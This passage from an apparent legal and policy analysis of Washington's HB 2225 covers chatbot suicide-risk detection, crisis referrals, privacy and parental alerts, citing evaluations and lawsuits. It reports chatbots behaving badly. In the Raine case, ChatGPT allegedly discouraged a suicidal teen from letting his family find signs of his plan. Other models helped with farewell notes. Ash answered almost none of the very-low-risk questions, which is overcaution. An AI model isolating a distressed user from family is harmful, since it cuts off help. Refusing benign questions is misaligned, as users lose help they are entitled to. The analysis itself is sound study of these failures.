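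A much larger share of the same detector's flags would be correct on an app for people who are already struggling. Stamatis and colleagues' results imply that a language model flagged about 790 of 20,000 Ash conversations, or roughly 4%, as possibly involving suicide or self-injury. At that base rate, about 79% of the flags from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct. The operator of a general assistant therefore cannot assume that a detector will perform as well for its users as it did on a therapy app.

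A second check, like the one in Ash, also helps. Suppose a language model reviews all 11,335 flags from the 99% example, keeps 95% of the real cases and discards 90% of the false ones. About 56% of the remaining flags would be right, but overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85.5%. Whether the improvement is worth the lost sensitivity depends on what happens after a flag. A false flag does far more harm if a stranger reads the conversation or a relative gets a message than if the user only sees a hotline number.

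### What operators have measured

Most figures that operators publish measure how well the chatbot responds, not how well it detects risk. A chatbot can detect that a user is suicidal and still answer badly, or give a kind and harmless answer without detecting the risk.

In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader scored 91% of responses as complying with the company's rules, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who graded responses to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A high automated score is therefore better evidence that the model follows OpenAI's rules than that it meets an agreed clinical standard.

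Anthropic's 4.5 models, released in late 2025, performed very differently depending on the type of test. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that clearly involved risk, but in 86% of scenarios that unfolded over several turns, up from 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations about mental health struggles partway through, including some that older models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.1 in 36%. Conversations with companion chatbots rarely stop after one message, so an operator that quoted only the single-message figure would give far too favourable a picture.

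Both companies have since released newer models. Neither of their posts gave the sensitivity or specificity of the detector itself.

The Ash audit came closer to measuring detection in real use. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations from consenting users, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model read each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. When it found signs that Ash's safety classifier had missed, two clinical psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement. They found no suicidal users who had gone without crisis resources, but three mentions of non-suicidal self-injury had not led to any. Those three were 0.38% of the conversations the language model had flagged.

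The result is impressive, but the true miss rate may be higher because the psychologists never saw cases that both the classifier and the language model overlooked. For the December half, they saw a conversation only if the language model had flagged it in at least three of its four readings. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The company's users may also be franker about suicide than people who talk to a general assistant or a chatbot playing a romantic partner.

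### Independent tests and clinicians' ratings

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reported that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most still helped too readily with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Detection seems to have improved more for plain statements of distress than for distress embedded in an ordinary writing task.

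In another test, by the company Mpathic, trained psychologists talked to the chatbots and expressed risk both openly and subtly. The chatbots had more difficulty with the subtle signs, as the title of Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) indicates. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

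RAND researchers compared the responses of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions about suicide with clinicians' ratings of each question's risk. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that none of the chatbots directly answered any question rated very high-risk, but they did not meaningfully distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* notes that the study used models from late 2024 and did not examine longer conversations.

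Stamatis and colleagues later asked newer models the same questions 100 times each. GPT-5 directly answered 34% of the high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, so later versions were not steadily more cautious. Ash directly answered none of the high-risk questions, but it also directly answered only 5% of those that clinicians considered very low-risk, a kind of overcaution that a measure of missed cases does not capture.

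These figures are only a rough guide to detection, because one of the medium-risk questions came from a person with suicidal thoughts who wanted advice, and a good chatbot should answer that question directly.

The most worrying comparison for HB 2225 comes from a study in *JAMA Network Open*, in which researchers posed as teenagers in crisis. Companion chatbots did worse than general language models on all five measures, including recognising when to involve a human professional. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results are therefore weak evidence of how a small companion app would perform. The researchers did not compare the chatbots with clinicians, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

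There is even less evidence on eating disorders. According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, companies have not extended their suicide safeguards to eating disorders or most other conditions. Washington's law explicitly mentions eating disorders, so an operator needs more than a suicide classifier.

### The limits of simulated users

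Many of these tests use a language model to play the person at risk. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes a typical design, in which researchers gave 30 user profiles to a simulator and ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The method endangers nobody, and the researchers know which signs the chatbot should notice because they choose each simulated user's problems in advance.

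But such tests cannot show how common risk is or how many ordinary users a detector would wrongly flag. They also cannot show whether a real person would have confided in the chatbot, avoided certain words after seeing one crisis banner, or been safer after a referral.

To make Transluce's simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent it anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. This should help with tone and phrasing, but the simulated users will probably never express distress in any way the scans missed.

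The Ash study found far more failures on published test sets than in real conversations, and concluded that operators should monitor real use instead of relying on fixed tests. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the test sets were run on Ash without its separate classifier, while real users had both protections. The recommendation is still sound, since only real use can reveal a detector's false alarms and the phrases its designers did not think of.

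### "Reasonable" and "evidence-based" methods

Laws in three other states refer to "evidence-based methods", which sounds stricter than "reasonable methods". Oregon's law requires a protocol for "using evidence-based methods for detecting" suicidal or self-harm ideation and intent. California's *SB 243* requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and Hawaii's law also refers to evidence-based methods for measuring it. Tobey and colleagues describe Hawaii's law as the only one besides Oregon's that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, but they overlook California's.

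California's phrase may not apply to detection, because it appears in the section on annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, not in the section that requires a crisis protocol. An operator could therefore argue that it governs only how companies count cases. Oregon applies the phrase directly to detection and also requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding what to do when a user remains suicidal after a referral.

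None of these phrases specifies how much evidence is enough. The Columbia scale has strong clinical evidence, but it relies on asking a person direct questions, while a chatbot's detector usually assesses what the person volunteers. An operator whose chatbot asked the Columbia questions after a first warning sign would have a good argument that its method is evidence-based, but an operator using a classifier that asks no questions would need separate evidence for that classifier.

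Companies can apply the label "evidence-based" loosely. Anthropic's published protocol has a section headed "Evidence-based Methods", which refers to in-house expertise, outside partners, evidence-based frameworks and industry best practices. The protocol names no study or scale and gives no accuracy figure, though it links to the company's evaluations.

A court would probably give "reasonable" its more familiar legal meaning and ask what a careful operator in the same position would do, considering the danger, the cost and the available technology. A start-up that relied on a list of 20 phrases in 2027 would be in a weak position, because better tools are easy to obtain and the weaknesses of keywords are obvious. A company that tested its detector only on single messages would also be in a weak position, because OpenAI had publicly described the problem with long conversations more than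 a year earlier. But an operator that used a well-tested classifier, reviewed its mistakes and still missed a user who wrote in unfamiliar slang may have complied, because the law doesn't require perfect results.

The difference between the two standards may matter little to companies that operate nationally. *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, covers the two states together and advises businesses to adopt evidence-based protocols. A company that adopts one for Oregon has little reason to build a weaker one for Washington.

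### Flexibility or vagueness

The argument for a flexible standard is that detection methods change faster than statutes. OpenAI announced its safety summaries less than two months after Governor Ferguson signed HB 2225, so a law that prescribed the best technique of March 2026 would already have been out of date. Published evidence also lags behind products. By the time the RAND study appeared, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. If the law strictly required published evidence, an operator could have to keep an older, well-studied detector even when it had a better one.

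The drawback of flexibility is that operators can differ widely in what they do, as Gluck observes. A company could pick the cheapest method its lawyers would defend, and since the law requires no accuracy test, users would have no easy way to find out.

The opposite complaint is that the standard is too vague for companies to follow. Reason Foundation considered the crisis protocol one of the bill's more concrete parts, but it urged the legislature to prefer "clearly defined, objective, and testable requirements", and "reasonable methods" doesn't fit that description. An operator whose detector catches 80% of real cases can't know whether that is enough until someone sues.

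A numerical minimum would be less helpful than it sounds. A detector can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everyone, so the law would need a minimum for specificity too. Both figures would depend on the test conversations, as the gap between Anthropic's single-message and multi-turn results shows. Even clinicians often disagree about what a good response is.

The standard leaves operators uncertain, as critics say, and a shared public test would reduce that uncertainty better than a number in the statute. The test would need to include long conversations, harmless messages that resemble risky ones, and examples of eating disorders. Transluce's evaluation tools, which it plans to release by the end of 2026, could be a starting point, but it has mentioned eating disorders only as a possible later addition. Until such a test exists, an operator's best protection is probably to keep records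 of how it chose its threshold, what it tested and what it fixed.

### The privacy objection

An operator has to scan everyone's conversations, including the most intimate ones, to find the few users at risk. In the illustration above, software examines a million people's chats to find 1,350 users at risk. The chatbot has to process each message anyway to reply, so scanning alone adds little intrusion. The operator intrudes more when it stores a label marking someone as suicidal or lets an employee read the conversation.

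Companies have not always looked for users at risk. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company did not see how often disturbing conversations occurred. Laws like HB 2225 make it unlawful for companies not to look, but this also means that companies must monitor users in order to offer a chatbot.

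OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It also leaves chat details out of Trusted Contact notices and keeps safety summaries only for a limited time. HB 2225 does not require these limits or restrict how operators may store, use or sell what their detectors find.

Jon Pincus asked legislators to fill this gap. In *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*, his testimony on the Senate's version of the bill, he proposed treating all data that users give companion chatbots as consumer health data under the state's My Health My Data Act, which restricts how companies collect, share and sell information about a person's physical or mental health. Pincus argued that operators were moving towards advertising and would be tempted to exploit unclear cases. A user who reports a symptom has plainly disclosed health data, but one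 who asks how to know whether she is depressed may not have. He also thought the change would add little work for operators, since some of what users tell them is already health data and they need a way to comply anyway. According to Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary of the hearing, privacy advocates and researchers more widely supported stronger protection of such data. The legislature did not adopt the proposal.

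The existing act probably already protects the most sensitive record, a stored flag that links a named user to suicidal thoughts. Its definition of health data includes information that a company derives from non-health data "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning", which seems to cover such a flag. Most of these flags could be wrong, as the base-rate example shows. Pincus's proposal would have added protection for the rest of the conversation, such as an account of a divorce that an advertiser might pay to know about.

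It would also have needed an express exception for crisis detection. The act generally requires a company to get consent before collecting health data unless it needs the data to provide what the consumer asked for. An operator could argue that it needs to scan for risk because Washington forbids it to offer a chatbot otherwise, but the user requested only a companion.

The strongest answer to privacy critics is that some users confide in nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, and who later died. In such cases, the chatbot's operator may be the only one able to notice the danger. But a user like her might say less if she knew a detector was scanning her words.

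Monitoring is hardest to justify when it leads to no action. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but did not intervene, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

An operator can comply with HB 2225 without much of this intrusion. The law allows a fully automated response, so no employee has to read the conversation, and the annual disclosure requires only a count of referrals. An operator could detect risk during the chat, show the user where to get help and delete the flag. But then it could not connect messages from different days, and it would have no transcripts to check for people its detector missed. The Ash researchers checked for missed cases using de-identified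 conversations from users who had opted in, a precaution that HB 2225 does not require.

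## Referring a user to crisis help

Section 5(2)(b) of HB 2225 requires an operator's protocol to provide "automated or human-mediated responses that refer users to appropriate crisis resources" when the operator's system detects suicidal ideation or self-harm. Those resources must include a suicide hotline or a crisis text line. A prewritten message that gives the number 988 is enough, even if nobody at the company sees the conversation.

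### What a referral has to contain

The operator can use either software or staff to refer a user to crisis help. "Human-mediated" covers a moderator who sends the user a hotline number, but it doesn't mean the user gets to talk to a counsellor.

The word "appropriate" limits which resources the operator may choose. A disconnected number wouldn't qualify, and neither would a British hotline for a user in Spokane. The law doesn't name 988, but it is the safest choice. 988 takes calls, texts and online chats, and offers help in English, Spanish and American Sign Language, with interpreters for more than 240 languages and dialects, according to *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review* (Ruckle, 2025), a presentation by Washington's chief privacy officer. Georgia's law gives 988 as an example and also allows "comparable crisis services".

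It is less clear whether every referral must include a hotline or text line, or whether the operator only has to have one among its resources. If every referral must include one, a user with an eating disorder and no suicidal thoughts must be given a suicide hotline as well as any specialist service. Otherwise, the specialist service alone would be enough. An operator can avoid the question by giving her both and explaining what each is for.

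Washington's law doesn't expressly require a phone number or a link. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires "contact information and hyperlink" for 988. Under the Oregon bill, if the operator identifies a user as under 25, the chatbot may instead refer them to an accredited line that offers support from other young people. A Washington operator whose chatbot only suggested "reaching out to a crisis line" could argue that this was a referral. That argument is weak because the suggestion leaves a person in distress to search for the number.

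The law also doesn't say how soon or how often a chatbot must refer a user to crisis help. If a user mentions suicide repeatedly in one evening, section 5 doesn't specify whether the chatbot must repeat the referral each time. It requires responses that refer "users", which suggests that one clear referral could cover several messages in the same conversation. Relying on that referral in a new conversation a week later would be risky, because the user may be in a different crisis and may have forgotten it.

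### What the law does not require

Section 5 doesn't require an operator to bring a live person into the conversation, check later whether the user got help, or end the chat. It also doesn't require the operator to call parents or emergency services, even if the user is a child who has described a plan.

Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot late at night that she has chosen the day on which she will end her life. Four responses are possible, and an operator can combine them:

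- A referral tells her how to reach a crisis service.
- A supportive reply takes what she wrote seriously, asks what has happened and keeps talking with her.
- An escalation is a stronger response because the danger is severe or continuing. The chatbot might ask direct questions about her safety, or the operator might pass the conversation to a trained reviewer.
- An emergency intervention sends somebody to her, such as an ambulance crew or the police, possibly without her consent.

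Section 5(2)(b) of Washington's HB 2225 requires only a referral, so giving the user a crisis service's phone number and nothing else would comply. A reply that never mentions a crisis service would break the law, even if it were warm and skilful.

A plaintiff could argue that section 5(1) requires a protocol for "detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation, and that repeating a crisis line number to someone who keeps ignoring it doesn't address anything. Georgia's law weakens this argument, though it doesn't bind a Washington court. It also requires a protocol for "detecting and addressing" harm, but lists a referral and escalation procedures as separate requirements. If "addressing" already included escalation, Georgia's legislature would not have needed to add it.

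The law does not require the chatbot to end the conversation, and that choice is hard to fault. Ending it would prevent later harmful answers, but it would also cut the user off just after she had confided in the chatbot. Colorado's new law on conversational AI requires a protocol under which the service stops engaging when a user's prompt concerns sexual conduct with a minor, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The summary describes no similar rule for suicide.

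A referral to 988 can lead to an emergency intervention, but the federal agency that oversees the line has said that under 2% of calls need emergency services. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould et al., 2016) examined 491 reports of calls from people whom counsellors judged to be in immediate danger. Counsellors got the caller's cooperation in 76% of these calls and sent emergency services without it in about 25%. A chatbot operator is less able to decide whether to send emergency services, because it may not know where the user is and has no counsellor talking to them.

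### Escalation in Oregon, Colorado and Georgia

Tobey and colleagues found that twelve states have companion chatbot laws, but only Oregon, Colorado and Georgia require escalation as well as a referral.

In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent after a referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention". The operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what that intervention will be. The statute assigns the intervention to the chatbot, so a human need not take part, and it doesn't list any acceptable interventions.

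Safety planning is an obvious candidate. A clinician and patient write down the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the surroundings safer. Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department*. Over six months, about 3% of patients given a safety plan and follow-up phone calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with about 5% of those given usual care. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, and trained staff wrote the plans and made the calls. The result supports safety planning as clinical practice but doesn't establish that a chatbot can do it alone.

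*Oregon lawmakers among the first to pass protections for kids using chatbots* (Frost, 2026) presents a radio interview with Senator Lisa Reynolds, a paediatrician who co-sponsored the Oregon bill. Reynolds worked on the bill with Lines for Life, a suicide hotline organisation, which may explain why the referral rule is so specific. TechNet, a lobby group that includes Google, Meta and Amazon, took part in the drafting and ended up neutral, which suggests that large operators didn't consider additional intervention unworkable.

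Georgia requires "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators", so a severe first message can trigger escalation. The law doesn't define the indicators or the procedures, though it allows the attorney general to publish guidance. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, six months after Washington's.

Colorado's law uses the same phrase about repeated or severe indicators, and the state has begun to define it. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) covers signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm risk that recur throughout a user's interactions, as well as signs of a heightened risk "as assessed using an Evidence-Based Method". The draft's examples of such methods include the Columbia scale and the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, which both depend on a person's answers.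 An operator that used such a method to identify severe risk might therefore have to make its chatbot ask the user screening questions, which Washington doesn't require.

The draft also gives examples of what operators could tell the state about their protocols. These include when a case goes to human review, what threshold triggers the review, and when the operator contacts emergency services or the police. Operators could also report any situation in which they detect risk but provide neither a crisis resource nor a human, and explain why. The examples don't require operators to employ reviewers or call anyone.

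The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it in April, required referral to a crisis service "but not including a law enforcement agency". The final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), describes the enacted duty only as referral to a crisis service provider. Washington's text does not expressly exclude the police, but a police number alone would not satisfy it, because the resources must include a hotline or text line.

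Colorado's definition may still change. The state issued a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. For that hearing, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date their duties begin. The revised draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027.

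The table applies the four laws to two adults. One mentions a date for her suicide in her first message and then stops writing. The other tells the chatbot every evening for a month that he wishes he were dead, but has no plan.

| State | Woman who has chosen a date | Man who repeatedly wishes to be dead |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Referral | Referral, if a passive wish counts as ideation |
| Oregon | Referral | Referral, then additional intervention, if a passive wish counts as ideation |
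| Colorado | Referral and escalation | Referral and escalation, if a passive wish counts as ideation |
| Georgia | Probably referral and escalation | Unclear, because the protocol's requirements do not mention suicidal thoughts |

Oregon's rule does least for the woman, who is probably in more immediate danger than the man. A rule based on severity would cover her, but it would also need a reliable way to grade risk, and chatbots have not done well at distinguishing intermediate levels. Georgia and Colorado cover either severity or repetition, which is the better design, provided that somebody defines the terms. The Georgia Senate Press Office's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540 to Protect Children* (2026) describes Georgia's law as requiring access to crisis resources for users who express suicidal thoughts. The act's title also refers to a protocol for responding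 to "suicidal ideation or self-harm". Both support a broad reading, but neither can replace the words missing from the provision on the operator's duties.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their case is a hard test for the referral duty because, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT told him many times to seek help.

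Adam's parents and OpenAI count different things in his ChatGPT conversations. The parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Adam's father told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, according to Ruckle's slides. OpenAI responded in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. The company also said that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safety measures, and that it did not cause his death.

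Both sets of figures could be correct, because a system can flag a message without changing the chatbot's reply, and a chatbot can suggest getting help in reply to a message that no system flagged. Dividing 100 by 377 therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT referred Adam about a quarter of the time. "Seek help" may also include advice to talk to somebody he trusted, which would not satisfy Washington's law unless it included a hotline or text line.

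The father's testimony describes a more serious problem than too few referrals. When Adam wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and offered the conversation as the first place where someone would really see him. If this is accurate, the chatbot discouraged him from getting the help closest to him, and a hotline number elsewhere in the conversation could hardly make up for that.

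If HB 2225 had applied, OpenAI could have complied with section 5(2)(b) through the referrals it describes, as long as they pointed to a suitable crisis line. It would not have had to tell Adam's parents, have a person review the flags or change its response as warning signs accumulated. Section 4 might have helped him more, because the manipulative techniques it restricts include encouraging minors to withhold information from their parents. But that duty applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. The separate limit on content that encourages self-harm would also have been relevant.

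Oregon's law would have required additional intervention when Adam continued to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. The CHAT Act, a September 2025 bill in Congress, would have gone further by requiring that a parent be notified immediately of any interaction involving suicidal ideation. Nobody can know whether either measure would have saved him.

The case shows that a referral can fail even when a chatbot repeats it. It can't show how often referrals fail, because families sue after a death, while someone who calls a hotline at a chatbot's suggestion and survives has no reason to go to court.

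The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide in October 2025, is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Google responded that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. The lawsuit has not produced a verdict. The Italian trade magazine Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) described the case in July as heading for a jury, and NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported in September that the family was still suing. The lawsuit is one of at least 75 that NPR counted over alleged harms from chatbots. If courts accept such referrals as an answer to claims like these, operators will have less reason to do more.

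### Do people follow a referral?

A referral helps only if the chatbot gives it, the user acts on it and the crisis service is useful. There is evidence on each step, but no study has followed a large group of chatbot users through all three and measured how many later attempted suicide.

Healthier Colorado (2026), a campaign group that supported Colorado's bill, cited a nationally representative study in *JAMA Network Open* of young Americans who had sought mental health advice from generative AI. More than 40% had never been directed to professional help or crisis resources. The figure probably overstates how often chatbots fail to refer people in danger, since people who ask about lesser problems, such as trouble sleeping before an exam, don't need a hotline.

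The best evidence on the second step predates ChatGPT. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform for Increasing the Use of Crisis Services* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a trial on Koko, an app where people give one another emotional support. The app randomly assigned users to two groups, and the researchers studied those whose posts a classifier then identified as signs of a crisis. Both groups received crisis referrals, and one also received a short automated exchange that asked what might stop them from using a crisis service and responded to the obstacle they named.

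Only 21.8% of users in crisis said they were "very likely" to use the referral. The most common obstacles were just wanting to chat and having thoughts that were too intense. A few hours later, people who had received the extra exchange were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service.

That 23% is a relative increase. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 would have contacted a service after an ordinary referral, the exchange would raise the number to about 123. Only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up, and they may have been more willing to use services than the rest. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports and didn't measure whether the exchange reduced suicide attempts.

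Even with these limits, the trial is useful to companion chatbot operators because it suggests that most people won't act on a referral alone, and that a few automated questions can persuade some of them to. A modern chatbot could ask such questions more naturally than the 2019 app. HB 2225 allows operators to include these questions but doesn't require them to.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 people who had used conversational AI during a mental health crisis and interviews with 16 mental health experts. People turned to AI because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening those around them. The experts considered human contact essential. Ajmani and colleagues concluded that a chatbot should prepare the user to contact another person and, in the meantime, calm any intention to do harm. A sample of 53 volunteers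 can't show how common these experiences are, and the study didn't measure whether anyone followed a referral.

The fear of being a burden is a particular problem for referrals, because someone who chose a chatbot to avoid troubling anybody may see a hotline counsellor as one more person to trouble. A message explaining that counsellors are there to take these calls, and that people can call even if they aren't about to die, addresses this fear more directly than a phone number alone.

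### Do hotlines help?

The best-known evaluation of US crisis calls predates 988, which replaced the national hotline's ten-digit number in July 2022. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould et al., 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight centres at the start and end of their calls and found them significantly less suicidal by the end. The 380 callers reached again within three weeks showed further falls in hopelessness and psychological pain.

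The study had no comparison group because researchers can't ethically turn suicidal callers away. Some callers would have felt better anyway, because people tend to call at their worst moment. About two-thirds didn't take part in the follow-up, and they may have fared worse than those who did. These problems are less likely to explain the improvement within a single call, because it happened quickly and while the counsellor was talking to the caller.

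Later work suggests that follow-up contact also helps. *Follow-up with Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould et al., 2018) covers 550 callers who received follow-up calls from counsellors. About 80% said these calls had stopped them, at least to some extent, from killing themselves. These are self-reports, again without a comparison group, and those who accepted further calls may have been the most receptive. Still, the finding suggests that the lack of any follow-up duty in HB 2225 is a real gap. A companion chatbot that stores past conversations could ask a user the next day whether she had reached anyone, at almost no cost.

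This evidence justifies requiring a referral because hotlines probably help many of the people who call them, and showing the number takes very little effort. The weakest step in a referral is getting the user to call.

### Referrals that feel like rejection

Some users and researchers object that stock referrals can do harm. A person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts, perhaps for the first time, gets a paragraph that reads like a legal disclaimer. If the same paragraph appears each time she returns to the subject, she may conclude that the subject is unwelcome. She could then stop mentioning suicide, disguise it as fiction or move to a less careful chatbot, and the original operator's system would no longer detect that she is at risk.

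Interviews give this objection some support. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *"It happened to be the perfect thing"*, interviewed 19 people who had used generative AI chatbots for their mental health. Many valued the chatbot as a safe place to talk, and some said its safety responses interrupted that support when they were most vulnerable. Most participants had had good experiences with chatbots, so they may have been unusually sensitive to interruptions. Interviews also can't show whether these interruptions harmed anyone.

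One of the most common reasons Koko's users gave for not using a crisis service was "I just want to chat." This strengthens the objection, because a chatbot that answers only with a phone number doesn't let them do that.

A referral doesn't have to replace the conversation. The chatbot can respond to what the user wrote, give a crisis line's number, ask whether anything would make it hard to call, and keep talking. If the user returns to the subject, the chatbot can refer to its earlier suggestion instead of repeating it in full. The operator can also keep a 988 button on the screen so that help is available without interrupting every reply. Anthropic took a similar approach in Claude's app in late 2025. When a classifier detects possible risk, a banner offers local helplines through ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of them.

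Supporters of repeated referrals can add that a person's willingness to call a crisis line changes from hour to hour. Someone who ignores the number at first may use it later, so an operator that stopped offering it after one refusal would be risking that person's safety.

The objection is therefore persuasive against bad referrals, but not against the duty to refer. It also exposes a weakness in Washington's law. A fixed paragraph is the least expensive response and the easiest to prove in court, so a cautious operator may prefer it to a conversation that a plaintiff could criticize in detail. Oregon's law refers to clinical best practice, which at least gives an operator a legal reason to do better when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts.

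### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Several large companies now do more than HB 2225 will require. On 29 September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent link their ChatGPT account with a teenager's. If the system detects signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that if the company could not reach a suicidal minor's parents, it would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. In 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an optional alert for adults.

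Meta announced in February 2026 that Instagram would alert parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms. It said it was also developing alerts for conversations with its AI. Character.AI had begun offering parents weekly summaries in March 2025. These covered the time a teenager spent on the service and the characters they talked to, but left out what the teenager said, so a parent would not have learned about a suicidal message from them.

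Parents often have little other way of knowing. Ruckle's presentation cites national polling in which three in four teenagers used AI companions but only 37% of parents knew their children did. In a radio interview that Frost published, Reynolds, a paediatrician, said the parents she hears from mostly "have no idea what's going on". She said Adam Raine's death shocked his family and friends, although he had been frank with ChatGPT.

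Alerting a parent can also put a teenager at risk. The teenager may be suicidal because of something the parent has done, or may be afraid to tell the parent about being gay or pregnant. Teenagers who know that a parent could be alerted may not confide in the chatbot either. Adults can avoid alerting someone unsafe by choosing the contact, which is a good reason for Trusted Contact to be optional, but an optional feature won't help people who never set it up.

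The CHAT Act would make both problems worse by requiring immediate notice of any suicidal ideation. That would leave no time for human review, and it would cover a passing wish to be dead as well as a plan. If only 12% of flags were right, as in the earlier example, a service that notified families automatically would send more than seven mistaken alerts for every correct one. OpenAI's human review should remove many of these errors, but it takes time.

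Washington's decision not to require alerts is defensible while the tools are this new. There is a stronger case for requiring operators to respond to repeated or severe warning signs, because they could start with something much milder than calling the family. Even a small companion app with no reviewers could ask a user what is stopping her from calling 988, then ask the next day whether she called.

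## Content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it

Section 5(2)(c) of HB 2225 requires the operator to take "reasonable measures" to prevent chatbot content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". Unlike the duties to detect risk and refer users, which depend on what a user writes, this limit applies to every reply, even if the user has shown no sign of risk. It also covers suicide, because the law's definition of self-harm includes injury intended to be fatal.

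The phrase is slightly ungrammatical because "how to commit" doesn't work as the object of "encourage." Its natural reading covers both encouragement to self-harm and instructions for it.

### Two changes on 17 February

The original bill required the protocol to "prevent" content "encouraging or describing self-harm", and a House committee kept those words in January 2026. The House changed them in two ways when it passed the bill on 17 February. The engrossed version of the Senate's companion bill has the same new wording.

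The first change added "reasonable measures". Under the original text, an operator would have broken the law if its chatbot gave a single harmful instruction, however careful the operator had been. A plaintiff now has to show that the operator's precautions were inadequate, and one harmful reply is not enough to prove that. An operator that knew its chatbot kept giving out such instructions and did nothing would still be in breach.

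On the same day, the House added "reasonable measures" to the rules against chatbots claiming to be human and against manipulating minors, so it was probably softening the bill's rules on output in general rather than singling out self-harm for less protection. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a certain kind of sentence, so none could have been certain of meeting an absolute duty.

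The second change replaced "describing self-harm" with "describing how to commit self-harm". The original phrase could have covered a memoir of recovery, a list of warning signs for parents, or a reply that repeated what a user had just said about an injury. The enacted phrase is narrower, but it doesn't specify how much detail is too much. A passing mention of how somebody died is probably acceptable, but steps that a reader could follow are not.

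Oregon's law, by comparison, requires operators to prevent content that "encourages suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm in the user". This includes encouraging suicidal thoughts, which Washington's limit does not mention. Gluck says Washington goes beyond referral by regulating a chatbot's output directly, which may require stronger filters and monitoring. Oregon and California also regulate output, but of the three laws, only Washington's expressly covers instructions for self-harm.

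### The law bans no topic

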